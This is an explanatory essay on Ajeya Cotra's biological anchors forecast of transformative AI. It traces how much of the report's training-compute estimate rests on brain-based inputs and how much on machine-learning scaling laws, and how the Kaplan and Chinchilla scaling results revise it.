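# How far the biological anchors forecast rests on machine-learning scaling evidence

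## What did the biological anchors report estimate, and what do "bottom-up" and "top-down" mean?

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Transformative AI (TAI) would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictures it raising the world economy's annual growth from about 3% to about 30%. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

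Cotra's report has more than 200 pages in four parts. Part 1 sets out the framework and estimates how much computation a transformative model would do while running. Part 2 covers the data training would need. Part 3 combines the two into an estimate of the total computation for training, and Part 4 turns that total into dates and answers objections. In the post that released the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the specific numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs well.

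Cotra first asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then asks in which year a project could pay for that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The report focuses on computation partly because it is easier to count than "ideas" or "data". Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a summary of the report in 2022, adds that researchers had proposed many of the successful methods of modern AI decades earlier, but the methods only became competitive once there was enough computing power to run them.

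### Compute, parameters and scaling laws

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, a program feeds it an example from the training data, measures how far off the output is, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and moves on to the next example. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Cotra estimates that a person would need about 3,000 years to read that much.

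Computation is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a training run. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Because a brain's computation is given as a speed, comparing it with training compute means deciding how long the brain was running.

People write the totals as powers of ten, so 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. A training run of 1e31 FLOP would be eight orders of magnitude larger, or a hundred million times as large.

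A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of how much data or compute networks of different sizes need, or how well they perform. In Cotra's central version, the number of data points a network needs grows as its parameter count raised to the power of 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. It also does about ten times the arithmetic on each example, so training takes roughly 63 times as much compute. The formula is only as reliable as the measurements, and Cotra applies it to networks far larger than any that existed in 2020.

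### The first step: six hypotheses about the size of the training run

The human brain is proof that a physical system can be generally intelligent, and Cotra uses it as a reference point for estimating the compute requirement. But "the compute it took to make a brain" can mean several things. It could be the computation a single brain does while a child grows up, or the computation all animal brains have done since the first neurons. Another approach is to take only the brain's speed and estimate the compute needed to train a neural network of that size by ordinary methods. Cotra considers six such hypotheses, draws up a probability distribution over the compute requirement for each, and weights them by how plausible she finds them.

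| Hypothesis | What sets the size of the training run | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | What one human brain computes from birth to about age 32 | ~1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network; each data point holds between a second and 17 minutes of experience | ~1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A network as fast as a brain, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | ~3e33 | 10% |
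| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network; 17 minutes to about 12 days per data point | ~3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network; about 12 days to 32 years per data point | ~1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | ~1e41 | 10% |
| None of them | More compute than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

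Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, and three of its medians differ from Cotra's by up to a factor of ten.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple multiplications. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's computation, about 1e15 FLOP/s, by a billion seconds to get 1e24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. She then raises the median by three orders of magnitude, in part because existing models need far more experience than a person gets: GPT-3 took in about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar about 10,000 lifetimes of play. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds, with some 1e21 creatures alive at any moment, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm (10,000 FLOP/s), which gives 1e41 FLOP.

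The three neural network hypotheses start from a model that performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's central figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. A person reads three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time needed to process three or four words. From the 1e16 figure Cotra works out a parameter count of about 3e14, then uses the scaling law to get the amount of training data from the parameter count. The three hypotheses differ in effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, one data point must contain to show whether a small change made the model better or worse. Training takes comparatively little compute if a few words of text are enough, and millions of times more if the model has to live through months of simulated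 experience.

Cotra also lowers the probability of very small compute requirements. If 1e23 FLOP were enough, she argues, some company would already have trained a transformative model, since a large firm can easily afford the million dollars AlphaStar cost. So she rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions at higher figures. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and barely changes the others.

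The weights are judgements, and Cotra presents them that way. She treats the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default and puts about 80% on the compute it predicts, or less, being enough, though she grants that someone else might say a third. The medium horizon gets the largest share because she expects researchers to find ways around the longest horizons, for instance by having humans reward behaviour that tends to bring good results later. She could see a case for giving the bottom row 25% instead of 10%, but not 50%.

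### The second step: when the compute becomes affordable

Cotra uses about 1e17 FLOP per dollar as an optimistic price for 2020. At that price, the short-horizon median alone would cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced in 2020. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, estimates that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars. Nobody could pay that, so the forecast depends on how fast training becomes affordable.

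Cotra assumes that three trends close the gap between the compute required and the compute a project could buy, and Epoch AI lists the values she chose. Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For each year, Cotra calculates the share of her distribution over compute requirements that lies below what a project could buy. If the requirement is larger than the evolution anchor, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

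The result is a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounds the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thinks the early probabilities are too high because the model leaves out near-term obstacles such as regulation, and the later ones too low because, over many decades, researchers will probably find routes to TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

Anyone who distrusts comparisons with the brain can use a different distribution in the framework's first step and keep the second unchanged. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* considered this the framework's great strength because it commits users to so little.

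The second step went most visibly wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and he traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was nearer 200%. Her guesses about spending and chip prices were close. With the rest of the growth in compute included, the effective compute behind the best models rose about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. She said in the report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and her main source for it was a single study of image classifiers.

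Cotra has since moved her forecast to earlier dates. By 2022 her median was 2040. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that new evidence from the AI company Anthropic, read naively, suggests much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

### Bottom-up and top-down

A bottom-up estimate derives the compute requirement from a physical or biological comparison. For example, the lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing speed by the length of childhood and early adulthood, then adjusts for the inefficiency of human engineering to get a number of FLOP. This calculation does not require knowing how well any current AI model performs.

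A top-down estimate extrapolates from how AI models' measured performance has improved with compute to a chosen standard, such as writing that a reader cannot tell from a human expert's. The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed at Epoch AI, does this with the scaling laws of language models.

Most of the weight in the biological anchors report falls on hypotheses that combine biology with machine-learning evidence, although people usually call the report bottom-up, as its title suggests. Only the lifetime and evolution anchors, which together carry 15% of the weight, take their totals directly from biology. The three neural network hypotheses carry 65%. They take the model's speed from the brain, its parameter count from the proportions of existing neural networks, and its data requirement from a scaling law. The genome anchor, which carries another 10%, takes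 its parameter count from biology and then applies the same scaling law. Karnofsky's one-sentence version of the method also combines the two: given the usual patterns in training costs, what would it cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest things humans do?

If anything, the weights understate how much the forecast depends on evidence about how neural networks behave when researchers make them larger. The most extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. An error in the scaling law for data would affect hypotheses that hold 75% of the probability, while an error in the nematode count would affect only the 10% assigned to evolution.

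## Which of the report's inputs come from biology and which from machine learning?

The hypotheses that hold 75% of the probability all use one formula, which Cotra gives in Part 3 of the report:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's speed in FLOP per subjective second, and P is its parameter count. A model of that size needs K × P^α data points. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds that each data point lasts. Training therefore lasts H × K × P^α subjective seconds, and multiplying by F gives the training compute in FLOP.

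Like the formula, the lifetime anchor is a speed multiplied by a duration. Its duration is the length of a human upbringing, while the duration in the formula comes mostly from measurements on neural networks.

### Where each term comes from

The estimate of F starts from biology. Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain performs between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten gives a simple derivation of the middle of that range: the brain has about 1e15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each fires about once a second, and each firing does about one FLOP. Cotra takes 1e15 as her central figure and raises it tenfold, to 1e16, because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat worse than evolution's.

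That tenfold penalty draws on comparisons between human technologies and their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report. Those comparisons spread over about five orders of magnitude, and they include no measurements of brains and hardly any of neural networks. Cotra also compared AI models with animals. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, does about as much computation while running as a honeybee's brain, and she found the two about equally impressive. Scott Alexander questioned what ability such a comparison could be based on.

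In a reader comment included in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph raised a better objection. He noted that most of the reference points were comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given much the same penalty twenty years earlier or later, although Cotra wanted a figure for the state of machine learning in 2020. The passage he quotes puts the penalty at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, while Cotra applies only one to F in Part 3, but his objection holds for either number.

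To get P from F, Cotra needs to know how many FLOP each parameter accounts for per second. In the usual kinds of neural network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass, meaning each time the network processes an input. This ratio stays roughly constant as researchers scale up a given design. Cotra bases the number of forward passes per second on human speeds. Synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4. Typical reaction time is 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots get closer to 100. Cotra settles on 0.1 to 10 passes a second.

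Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The middle of the range on a log scale is 10, but Cotra uses about 30 because models with fewer parameters need less training data and she expects researchers to push the ratio up. That gives a P of about 3e14.

This is close to the number of synapses in the human brain, but the match gives little independent confirmation from biology because the calculation starts from the synapse count. The brain's estimated speed is the synapse count times roughly one FLOP per second, so multiplying that speed by 10 and dividing by 30 gives about a third of the synapse count.

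The ratio also reflects how engineers happened to build networks in 2020. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did a huge amount of arithmetic with few learned parameters, while Google's GShard language model used only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass. Jennifer Lin, in *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* (2022), goes further, giving reasons to doubt that the architectures of the time would scale up to general AI. If she is right, a ratio measured on them is weak evidence about a transformative model.

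K, about 1,700, and α, about 0.8, come entirely from machine learning, and later scaling studies gave reason to revise them.

H draws on both biology and machine learning. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution presumably selected animals for that ability, and differences in how well animals learned took roughly a generation to affect selection, which was several months or years for most of our ancestors. This gives her a reason to expect horizons of months or years. The 32-year upper limit is longer than a person in the ancestral environment needed to grow up and reproduce. The one-second lower limit is close to the shortest horizons on which researchers already train models, and she expects a horizon below the evolutionary one mostly because of training techniques, such as having people reward promising behaviour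 early.

### A worked example

With the parameter count P at 3e14, P^0.8 is about 3.8e11. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points, or about two per parameter. Each subjective second of training takes 1e16 FLOP, so the horizon is the only input left to choose. Cotra spreads her probability evenly over the orders of magnitude within each of her three horizon ranges, and the midpoints are about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

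| Hypothesis | Midpoint of H | Formula with central values, FLOP | Cotra's published median, FLOP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2e32 | ~1e31 | 20 times |
| Medium horizon | 9 hours | 2e35 | ~3e34 | 7 times |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2e38 | ~1e38 | 2 times |

The hand calculation comes out above the published median every time. It multiplies central values, whereas Cotra gives each term a wide probability distribution, combines the distributions in a computer model and takes the median of the result. The median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when the distributions are lopsided or depend on one another, and here P depends on F. Rounding also contributes, since the published medians are about 3.5 orders of magnitude apart and the midpoints of H are only 3 apart.

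The twentyfold gap, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, is less than half the width of the short-horizon range for H alone, so it matters less here than it would in most calculations. Astral Codex Ten uses the shorthand H × 1e30 FLOP, which is about a sixth of the hand calculation but good enough for most purposes.

At 32 seconds each, 6.5e14 data points come to about 2e16 seconds of experience, or some 20 million upbringings of 32 years. At nine hours each, they come to about 20 billion upbringings. The lifetime anchor starts from the same brain but assumes only one upbringing. The 2e32 FLOP in the table is about 200 million times the lifetime anchor's raw figure of 1e24. The penalty on F accounts for a factor of ten, and applying K, α and H to a network of that size accounts for the remaining 20 million. Someone who accepted every biological number in Cotra's report could still move the answer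 by seven orders of magnitude by disagreeing about how efficiently neural networks learn.

### How much the brain estimate matters

F enters the formula twice, because Cotra sets P at F divided by 30. Substituting that in gives:

Training FLOP = H × K × F^(1+α) ÷ 30^α

With α at 0.8, the training compute required grows as F to the power of 1.8. If the brain did ten times as much computation as Cotra assumes, the network would also have ten times as many parameters, so training would take about 63 times the compute. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude more training compute for each order of magnitude more brain computation.

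The size of the effect depends on α, which is unrelated to the brain. The table shows the effect of a tenfold change in F at different exponents, and how much the training requirement varies across Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

| α | Effect of a tenfold higher F | Spread from Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (data needs do not grow with size) | 10 times | 4 orders of magnitude |
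| 0.5 | 32 times | 6 |
| 0.8 (Cotra's central value) | 63 times | 7.2 |
| 1 (data grows in step with size) | 100 times | 8 |

So neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers cannot settle their parts of the estimate separately. The exponent determines how much a better brain estimate changes the forecast, and it magnifies any mistake in the penalty on F in the same way. A reader persuaded by Schneider-Joseph might want to drop that tenfold penalty, which would cut the neural network medians by a factor of about 63.

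The other inputs are no more certain. The ratio of FLOP to parameters spans four orders of magnitude, which becomes 3.2 orders of magnitude in the training requirement. The horizon spans nine, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the forecast with ordinary back-of-the-envelope estimates, in which errors partly cancel. If each of five inputs is off by about a factor of two, the answer is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. Cotra's formula also has five inputs, but nobody knows F, H or the ratio behind P to within even a factor of ten.

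### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The three remaining hypotheses have more biology in their names, but Cotra adjusts each of them using evidence from elsewhere.

The lifetime anchor starts from a purely biological estimate of 1e24 FLOP, and its published median is 1e28. Three of the four orders of magnitude in between come from a shift that Cotra says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". One of her several reasons for the shift is how much data existing models use. She cites GPT-3, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the last of which trained on about 200 human lifetimes of the video game Dota 2.

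Another reason is that, under the scaling law, a model that needs ten times the brain's computation to run should need nearly a hundredfold more computation to train. A penalty of one order of magnitude on running should therefore become about two on training. The scaling law thus affects where Cotra puts the lifetime anchor, even though she makes no assumption about model size there.

Her other two reasons have less to do with neural networks. First, training a model seems more like manufacturing a device than running one, and in Christiano's comparisons, human devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Second, babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn.

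Even after the shift, the lifetime anchor's median is only 1e27 FLOP, while the formula implies that a brain-sized network would need about 6.5e30 FLOP, thousands of times more, even with a horizon of one second. Cotra thinks the most likely way to reconcile the two is a much smaller network that runs on perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and learns from data points of one to ten seconds. She considers this improbable because it would mean that engineers had already far outdone evolution.

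Cotra applies a cut to every hypothesis near and below AlphaStar's compute, based on commercial rather than biological evidence. This cut accounts for the last order of magnitude, from 1e27 to 1e28.

In the genome anchor, Cotra keeps F at 1e16, replaces P with the 7.5e8 bytes of the human genome, and applies the same K and α, with horizons of 1 to 32 years. Because P no longer depends on F, ten times more brain compute raises this estimate by a factor of 10 instead of 63. An error in α also matters less, because genome-sized networks already existed in 2020 and the scaling law does not have to be extrapolated as far. Adding 0.1 to α while holding K fixed multiplies the data requirement by about 8 for a genome-sized network and about 28 for a brain-sized one.

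Central values give about 2e10 data points and, at five years per data point, a little over 3e34 FLOP. The hand calculation is again higher than Cotra's published median, this time by a factor of about ten (the median is 3e33 FLOP).

Cotra reads the genome anchor in two ways. In the first, researchers find a way to specify a brain-sized network with about 400,000 times fewer parameters than usual, as the genome does. She is quite sceptical of this, because anyone who could do it even approximately would already be saving a fortune on training. She finds the second reading more plausible. In it, the network is ordinary and the genome only indicates how many of its data points need to be years long.

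She also argues against both readings by considering a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour, although a person typically needs several hours to learn such a game well. By the usual formula, training would take 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million in 2020. (Cotra's printed working has 1e11 where the parameter count should be, but her answer matches 3e9.) Nobody would spend that much on such a model, so it is unsurprising that none exists. If the genome set the number of parameters to be learned, she argues, training would cost only about $2 million, and somebody should have built one.

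The comparison is weaker than it looks because Cotra gets $2 million by assuming one data point per parameter. Her scaling formula gives about 28 per parameter at that size, which would put the cost near $77 million. The genome version would then still cost about a third as much as the ordinary one, so the lack of a game-learning model in 2020 is only weak evidence against the genome version.

The evolution anchor is the only one whose median Cotra leaves at the biological figure. She has reasons to lower it, since animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need and survival in the wild is a noisy test of intelligence. She keeps the median at 1e41 partly for simplicity and partly because the true figure might be higher, for instance if the estimate had to include the precursors of neurons. Instead of lowering the median, she gives the distribution a long tail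 towards smaller numbers.

One of her reasons for not lowering the evolution anchor, though, comes from machine learning. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which is at 1e38. That would be odd, because the evolution anchor assumes worse training methods than that hypothesis does. So the most biological number in the report stays where it is partly because of an estimate built on scaling laws.

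The biological figure is disputed over a huge range. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the published criticisms and how much each would change the figure. By one estimate, adding the compute needed to simulate an environment leaves the figure of 1e41 FLOP essentially unchanged. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 1e60 FLOP. Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth, since observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, and accounting for this could add up to six orders of magnitude.

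Ahuja and Schmidt's alternative starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. An earlier version of this calculation converted that energy into FLOP at the theoretical limit of efficiency and got 1e45. They instead use the efficiency of the human body and get an upper bound of about 2e40, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

Little of this would change Cotra's dates. Her evolution anchor already requires almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than a project could reasonably have afforded in 2020, and it has 10% of the weight. Criticisms that raise it further can at most remove the small chance it gives of transformative AI this century.

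### Counting the weights

| Hypothesis | From biology | From machine learning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain speed, length of upbringing | Part of the 1,000-fold upward shift | 5 |
| Short horizon | Brain speed | FLOP per parameter, K, α, lower end of H | 20 |
| Genome | Brain speed, genome size, H | K, α | 10 |
| Medium horizon | Brain speed | FLOP per parameter, K, α, reasons for shortening H | 30 |
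| Long horizon | Brain speed, H | FLOP per parameter, K, α | 15 |
| Evolution | Age of nervous systems, number of animals, nematode computation | Comparison with the long-horizon estimate | 10 |

Hypotheses that use the scaling formula carry 75 of the 90 percentage points assigned to the six hypotheses. Every hypothesis except the evolution anchor uses the brain's speed, and together these carry 80 points. By this count, biology is used slightly more widely than the scaling formula.

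The number of inputs from each field doesn't show how much each input affects the forecast. Cotra uses nearly the same estimate of the brain's computation in the lifetime anchor and the long-horizon hypothesis, but their medians are ten orders of magnitude apart.

Scott Alexander tried different weights, giving 20% to each hypothesis except the genome anchor, which he dropped. This lowers the share of the scaling formula to 60%. He also cut the spending limit to a tenth of Cotra's and changed the rates of economic growth, algorithmic progress and chip improvement. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes have opposite effects on the date, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weights, but it suggests that modest changes to them would not overturn the forecast.

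### Is it a bottom-up method?

The forecast can be called bottom-up because the brain sets its target. Cotra's formula includes no measure of how capable an AI model is. The scaling law is used to estimate how much data a network of a given size needs, not how well the network would then write, plan or do research. She expects a network of 3e14 parameters to be transformative because a brain of about that size is. Experiments on data requirements could not show that 3e14 is the right size.

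In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast without the machine-learning part. He estimated that the brain runs at about 1e13 FLOP/s and predicted human-level AI for 2010, when he expected computers to reach that speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, computers reached it two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a model but not the far larger amount needed to train it. Cotra uses scaling laws to estimate the training computation, and they account for most of the difference between the two forecasts.

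Epoch AI's summary notes that the neural network anchors do not correspond to any biological process. The evolution and lifetime anchors estimate, well or badly, how much computation it took to produce a human brain, while the neural network anchors estimate how much engineers would need to train a model as good as a brain. Nothing in nature trained a network of 3e14 parameters on 6.5e14 separate data points. On that reading, only the network's size in the neural network anchors comes from biology, and the training computation is extrapolated from machine-learning trends.

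The choice of size also depends on machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rejects the whole approach, objected in 2021 that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that brains and AI models use computation as differently as they use energy.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI performance improved systematically with power, if models showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if there were no better measure. He thinks all three conditions hold for computation. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, but it rests entirely on observations of how AI models perform as they grow. Without that evidence, there would be little reason to base a forecast on the brain's FLOP rather than its watts.

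Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the method does not depend on biology. In his comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compares Cotra's model to climate scientists' models, and calls extending a line through past temperatures, or past AI performance, a lower-tier method. He values the model's structure, in which a probability distribution over the compute requirement shifts over time and is compared with a rising budget.

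He says that someone who believes data is the real bottleneck can still use Cotra's model by putting more probability on very large requirements and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. He therefore objects to averaging her date with dates from other methods, and would have everyone start from her model and adjust it.

Kokotajlo followed his own advice and kept the model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute requirement, according to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*. This shows that the model can work without biology. But it produces no date until someone supplies a compute requirement, and the post argues that estimating this was always the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander disagrees about the mistake and attributes most of her error to algorithmic progress. Either way, the term "neutral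 framework" describes only the model without its biological anchors.

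## Where did the data requirement come from, and what did later scaling laws do to it?

A neural network with many parameters and few training examples overfits, meaning that it learns the quirks of those examples along with the patterns that hold elsewhere, and its predictions on new data stop improving. A larger network can learn subtler patterns, but it needs more data before the extra parameters improve its predictions.

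If every data point carried the same amount of information about what the parameters should be, a network twice as large would need twice as many, and the exponent α in Cotra's formula would be 1. Her value of 0.8 is more optimistic because it implies that the data needed per parameter falls as the network grows, from about 10 data points at the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to 2 for her brain-sized network.

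### Where 1,700 and 0.8 came from

In Part 2 of her report, Cotra reviewed theory and experiments on data needs, then gave the exponent α and the multiplier K each a probability distribution. She uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α in a worked example in Part 3. Epoch AI describes these figures as based on a mix of machine-learning theory and empirical considerations. In her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that the exponent rested "significantly" on a 2020 study from OpenAI.

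That study is by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They scored each one by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When text was plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N:

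Loss = (8.8e13 ÷ N)^0.076

When the network was large and text was scarce, it depended on the number of tokens, D:

Loss = (5.4e13 ÷ D)^0.095

Doubling the network's size cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6%. Because data has a slightly larger effect, it can grow more slowly than the network without limiting the gains from a larger network. The data must grow in proportion to network size to the power of 0.8, which is the network exponent (0.076) divided by the data exponent (0.095). Kaplan and colleagues give 0.74 because they used a data exponent of 0.103, which they got by fitting a single formula to network size and data together.

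Their paper also accounts for K. The loss varied by about 2% between runs that differed only in their random starting values, so Kaplan and colleagues calculated how much text a network needs to come within about 2% of the loss it would reach with unlimited text. They got 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. The same calculation with the two separate fits gives about 1,600 × N^0.8, within 5% of Cotra's K. Her central values probably came from here, and the theory that Epoch AI mentions may have mainly affected the ranges around them.

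The rule estimates how much text a network of a given size can benefit from, not how to reach a given loss with the least compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger network. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the network about five times larger and use about twice the data, so data would grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.37. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this recommendation led to the development of large models such as GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, whereas Cotra's formula gives 1.7 trillion data points for a network of that size. If a token counts as one data point, she was already assuming more than five times as much data as GPT-3 used in 2020.

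The 0.37 also conflicts with the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to loss as a function of model size and data. Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses that formula to find the lowest-loss run for a given amount of compute, which stays the same if the network is halved in size and trained on twice the data. In the best run, data grows as N to the power of the ratio of the formula's two exponents, about 0.74, even when compute is the only constraint. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.37 from a different formula, which they fitted to the way loss falls during training.

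To cover tasks other than predicting text, Dewey let the exponent range from 0.5 to 1. He also used wide ranges for the other constants and for the brain's computation, so he estimated that reaching his upper bound for matching the brain would take from 1e12 to 1e26 data points.

### Chinchilla

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the study usually called Chinchilla, after its test model. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the best way to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They recommended doubling the training tokens with every doubling of the parameters, which corresponds to an α of 1 (abstract reproduced by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

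Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule at a much larger scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but about four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other models with up to 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher.

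The two studies disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues used a 250,000-step schedule for every run, over which the adjustments to the parameters gradually shrank to zero. A model measured partway through had not yet benefited from the small final adjustments, so short training looked worse than it needed to be.

Nostalgebraist suspected that the same fault had distorted the data law. The runs with the least data stopped earliest and so looked worst, which would make loss appear to fall faster with added data than it really does. If so, the true data exponent is below 0.095 and the ratio is above 0.8, and an exponent of 0.076 would make the ratio 1.

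Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between network size and data in three ways, one of which was flawed. That method fitted a formula for the loss with one term for network size and another for data. The published exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, imply that data should grow faster than network size N, as N^1.2.

Epoch AI tried to replicate this fit in 2024 with data reconstructed from the study's plots, and found that the published values did not match the data. Its own fit gave about 0.35 and 0.37, which implies an α of about 0.95, close to what the other two methods had found. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that the correction also leads to an earlier date from the Direct Approach, which uses the Chinchilla law to convert compute into performance.

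### How much the revision changes the estimate

On logarithmic axes, the scaling law is a straight line with slope α and a height set by K. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 while leaving K at 1,700 would multiply the data requirement at 3e14 parameters by nearly 800. It would also imply that GPT-3 needed 1,700 tokens per parameter, a thousand times what OpenAI used.

A steeper line should pivot around a network size that researchers have trained, so K has to fall as α rises. With the pivot at GPT-3's size, raising α from 0.8 to 1 lowers K to about 10. Cotra's brain-sized network has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 (the match with K's original value is a coincidence), and 1,700 to the power of 0.2 is 4.4, so the data requirement and the training compute both become 4.4 times as large.

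| Source of the exponent | α | Data points at 3e14 parameters | Relative to Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, best use of compute | 0.37 | 3e13 | 1/25 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting | 0.74 | 4e14 | 0.6 times |
| Cotra's central value | 0.8 | 6.5e14 | 1 |
| Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data | 0.95 | 2e15 | 3 times |
| Chinchilla's main result | 1 | 3e15 | 4.4 times |
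| Chinchilla's published loss formula | 1.2 | 1e16 | 20 times |

Every row in the table assumes Cotra's figure for a network of GPT-3's size. Using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter instead would raise the requirement to 6e15 data points, about nine times Cotra's estimate.

The table also shows that Cotra's exponent was much closer to Chinchilla's than to the recommendation Chinchilla overturned. But all of these exponents are extrapolated a long way. The brain-sized network has about 200,000 times as many parameters as the largest network Kaplan and colleagues trained, and nearly 20,000 times as many as the largest of Hoffmann's 400 networks.

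Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, worked through a similar example in a comment on nostalgebraist's post. If transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, raising α from 0.8 to 1 means they need ten times as much training compute as the report estimated. Hilton estimated that this would make the forecast a few years later for anyone who relies on the neural network anchors.

Cotra's assumptions about affordability give a similar answer. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and rising budgets together multiply the amount of training a project can afford by about 2.5 a year, or by about 1.7 once spending reaches its cap. At those rates, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date when a project can afford it by two and a half to four years, and the 4.4-fold increase delays it by one and a half to three.

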